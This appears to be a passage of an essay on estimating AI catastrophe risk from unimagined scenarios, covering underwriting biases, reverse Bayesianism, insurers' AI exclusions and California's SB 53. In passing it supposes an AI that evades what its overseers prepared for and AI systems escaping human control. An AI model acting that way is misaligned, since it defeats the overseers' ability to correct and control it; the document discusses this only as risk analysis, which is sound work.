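These proofs compare the analyst with the underwriters, who may be wrong. Suppose the pandemic's true frequency is once in 100,000 years. Its expected loss is then $5 million a year, and the correct total for the three catastrophes is $405 million. The analyst who skipped the exercise and said $410 million is almost exactly right, while the official estimate is more than twice the correct total. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of a loss but assume that these average out to zero, which won't happen if underwriters tend to exaggerate.

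We have good reason to expect exaggeration. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

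Underwriters need to know details such as the street corner and the wind direction to estimate the damage, but every added detail makes the scenario less probable. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of a radioactive car bomb somewhere in the United States next year. If it is equally likely to hit any of 50 cities on any of 250 working days, the chance of an attack on Atlanta on one particular day is one in 12.5 million. An underwriter has to know whether the agency wants the probability of that exact scenario or of the whole class of attacks it represents. If the agency confuses the two, it will either leave out most of the risk or count the same risk several times.

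Carpenter and colleagues rely mainly on separating writers from underwriters, so that underwriters can treat a story they didn't write sceptically and give it a very low probability. The worse the disaster, the more their scepticism matters. If a writer imagines a $100 trillion disaster and the underwriters expect it once in 10,000 years, it adds $10 billion a year to the estimate, more than ten times everything in the table. To keep the addition below $100 million a year, they would have to expect the disaster less than once in a million years. One frightened group of underwriters could push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban AI. Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger and warn regulators against choosing the harshest policy just because somebody has imagined the end of the world.

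Underwriters usually learn from claims whether they have overestimated or underestimated a risk. There are no claims from AI catastrophes. Risks can sometimes be estimated without claims, as they were for nuclear power. The Brookhaven Report of 1957 estimated that a major reactor accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people. The Rasmussen Report of 1975 then estimated the chances of a core meltdown, largely from how often pumps, valves and other parts fail. It found that accidents were more likely than people had thought but would do less harm. Nobody has failure rates like these for an AI that tries to escape human control. Even for reactors, the safety examinations that regulators ordered in 1988 covered earthquakes and windstorms but left out terrorism, although it was already a known danger.

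### How much is still missing?

Each new scenario reduces the number of unimagined catastrophes by one, but nobody knows how many are left. Carpenter and colleagues leave the unimagined ones out of their comparison because no analyst can observe them. They admit that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and forget that some catastrophes are still unimagined.

Two independent teams could roughly estimate how many harmful scenarios nobody has described, in the way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose each team lists 40 scenarios and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios, so it has probably found about half of all there are. That would make about 80 in total, of which the teams have described 60 and missed about 20. But this assumes that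 every scenario is equally easy to think of. Teams with the same education who have watched the same films will share blind spots, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also doesn't measure how probable or harmful the missing scenarios are.

Two of the proposal's other difficulties arise only with opponents who can think. Terrorists could read the published stories for ideas, and an AI that wanted to do harm could avoid whatever its overseers had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make them harder for others to check. They also concede that real disasters come in clusters, as when many attackers exploit the same new weakness, and that damage to a power grid spreads to transport and finance. Jackson and colleagues found the same problem in other models of AI risk.

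The stories may be most useful for identifying precautions, which doesn't require a probability. A good story contains a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, the AI company could watch for requests to design cheap, lethal molecules, and the authorities could respond to a suspicious request by checking laboratories for missing supplies. Whether these precautions are worth taking still depends on the risk, but nobody could consider them until someone had written the story.

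### Leaving room for "something else"

A forecaster who suspects that a list of possibilities is incomplete can reserve some probability for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all. Suppose a forecaster is predicting what will cause the first AI disaster that kills a thousand people, and gives 40 percent to a cyberattack, 24 percent to a biological attack, 16 percent to loss of control, and 20 percent to something else. If a colleague then suggests a fault in software that hospitals use to set drug doses, the forecaster can move 10 percentage points from the catch-all to this new cause and leave the other three probabilities unchanged.

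The revision follows a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, when people become aware of a new possibility, the old ones should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Someone who began with 50, 30 and 20 percent and no catch-all would have to reduce each by a tenth, to 45, 27 and 18 percent, to make room for the hospital software, which keeps the ratio at 5 to 3 to 2.

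How big should the catch-all be? The mathematician Augustus De Morgan offered a formula in the nineteenth century. After *n* events of *k* different kinds, the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is

1 ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1)

If a company has recorded 17 chatbot failures of four kinds, De Morgan's formula gives a one in 22 chance that the next will be of a new kind. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) examines when beliefs about meeting something new are compatible with reverse Bayesianism. Such beliefs are easiest to justify after a long run of similar cases, as when a biologist counts species. With no catastrophes on record, the formula gives a probability of 1, but this means only that the first catastrophe would be of a new kind.

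Reverse Bayesianism also has exceptions. Suppose an investigator thinks that either a storm or a wrong command shut down a power station, with a 50 percent chance of each, and assumes that only people enter commands. A colleague points out that an AI agent can enter them too. The investigator might now split the second 50 percent evenly, leaving 50 percent for a storm, 25 for a human mistake and 25 for an AI mistake, which makes a storm twice as likely as a human mistake. Or the investigator might treat the AI as a third cause and assign 40 percent to a storm, 40 to a human mistake and 20 to an AI mistake, which keeps the first two equally likely. The choice depends on whether the original 50 percent was for a wrong command or for a human mistake, and the investigator had never distinguished the two.

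Steele and Stefánsson conclude in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, based on cases where old and new beliefs overlap. Roussos (2024) proposes in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that the investigator should first work out how the new possibility relates to the old ones, and only then assign probabilities.

The possibility of unimagined harms is not a reason to raise every estimate of AI risk. Unimagined routes to catastrophe would make the total risk higher than an estimate based only on known routes, but there may also be unimagined obstacles on the known routes, or safety methods not yet invented. A forecaster who adds 10 percentage points for unknown dangers and nothing for unknown protections needs to explain why.

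### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers have meanwhile been deciding how to handle AI risks they can't price. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI losses from corporate policies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim that resulted from using AI in any form.

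The exclusions spread in 2026. ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offers three exclusions for generative AI. In July, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quoted a lawyer who saw more and more insurers applying to use them but didn't know how many would do so. A month later, Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force. No state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. By September, Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, was warning that customers who use generative AI might have gaps in their general liability cover that their brokers hadn't noticed.

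An insurer can refuse to cover AI without thinking it very dangerous. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1 percent chance of making a $1 million claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million. If instead all the customers use the same AI model, and claims arise only when it fails for everyone at once, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. The risk to each customer and the expected total are the same in both cases, but in the second a single year's claims could bankrupt the insurer.

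*Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* (Tom's Hardware) reports that correlated losses like these are among the industry's main worries. Another is the lack of evidence for pricing AI risk. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Kenneally has started a company to supply underwriters with the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she has an interest in saying that they lack it. Some insurers do expect more claims, and AIG told Illinois regulators that it does. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that ordinary AI failures will become more common, and they concern lawsuits over things like chatbot errors, not extinction.

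Other insurers have done the opposite. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes special AI policies from Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, which works with Lloyd's of London. Saini's (2026) *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* reports that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more careful approach than a blanket exclusion, which he thinks could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

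Many insurers and members of Congress similarly considered nuclear power uninsurable in the 1950s, when commercial reactors had no accident record. Congress responded in 1957 with a law that limited the industry's liability and set up an insurance system that still exists. According to the Federal Insurance Office, each site now has $500 million of cover, and all the reactor owners share the cost of anything above that, up to about $16 billion. Calling nuclear power uninsurable meant that private companies would not cover it on their own, and did not indicate how often reactors would melt down.

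### "Foreseeable" risks in California law

It is also unclear whether unimagined harms are covered by California's SB 53, which has applied to developers of the most advanced AI models since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

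A risk can be foreseeable without being forecastable or likely. "Foreseeable" is closer in meaning to "imagined", so a developer could argue that the definition excludes a harm nobody had described.

That argument would probably fail in many cases. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether a person could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and rarely require that they foresaw exactly how it would happen. If judges read SB 53 in the same way, a model that escaped its developer's control in an unforeseen way would still be covered, because escape is on the list, but a wholly new kind of harm might not be. The list also leaves out some harms that people have already described. For example, thousands of AI trading agents could together crash the stock market by faithfully following their instructions, without building a weapon, committing a crime or escaping anyone's control.

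A published set of disaster stories would make it harder for a company to claim it couldn't have foreseen a harm. This is an advantage of Carpenter and colleagues' proposal, but it could also discourage companies from writing such stories themselves, since each one might be used against them in court.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, even if the harm was unforeseeable. Such incidents include any loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The state would therefore learn of some unimagined harms after the first deaths or injuries, and companies could then add those harms to their plans.

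The law also requires California's Department of Technology to assess every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are still up to date. The required review doesn't cover "catastrophic risk", so the legislature would have to notice for itself if a new kind of harm fell outside that definition.
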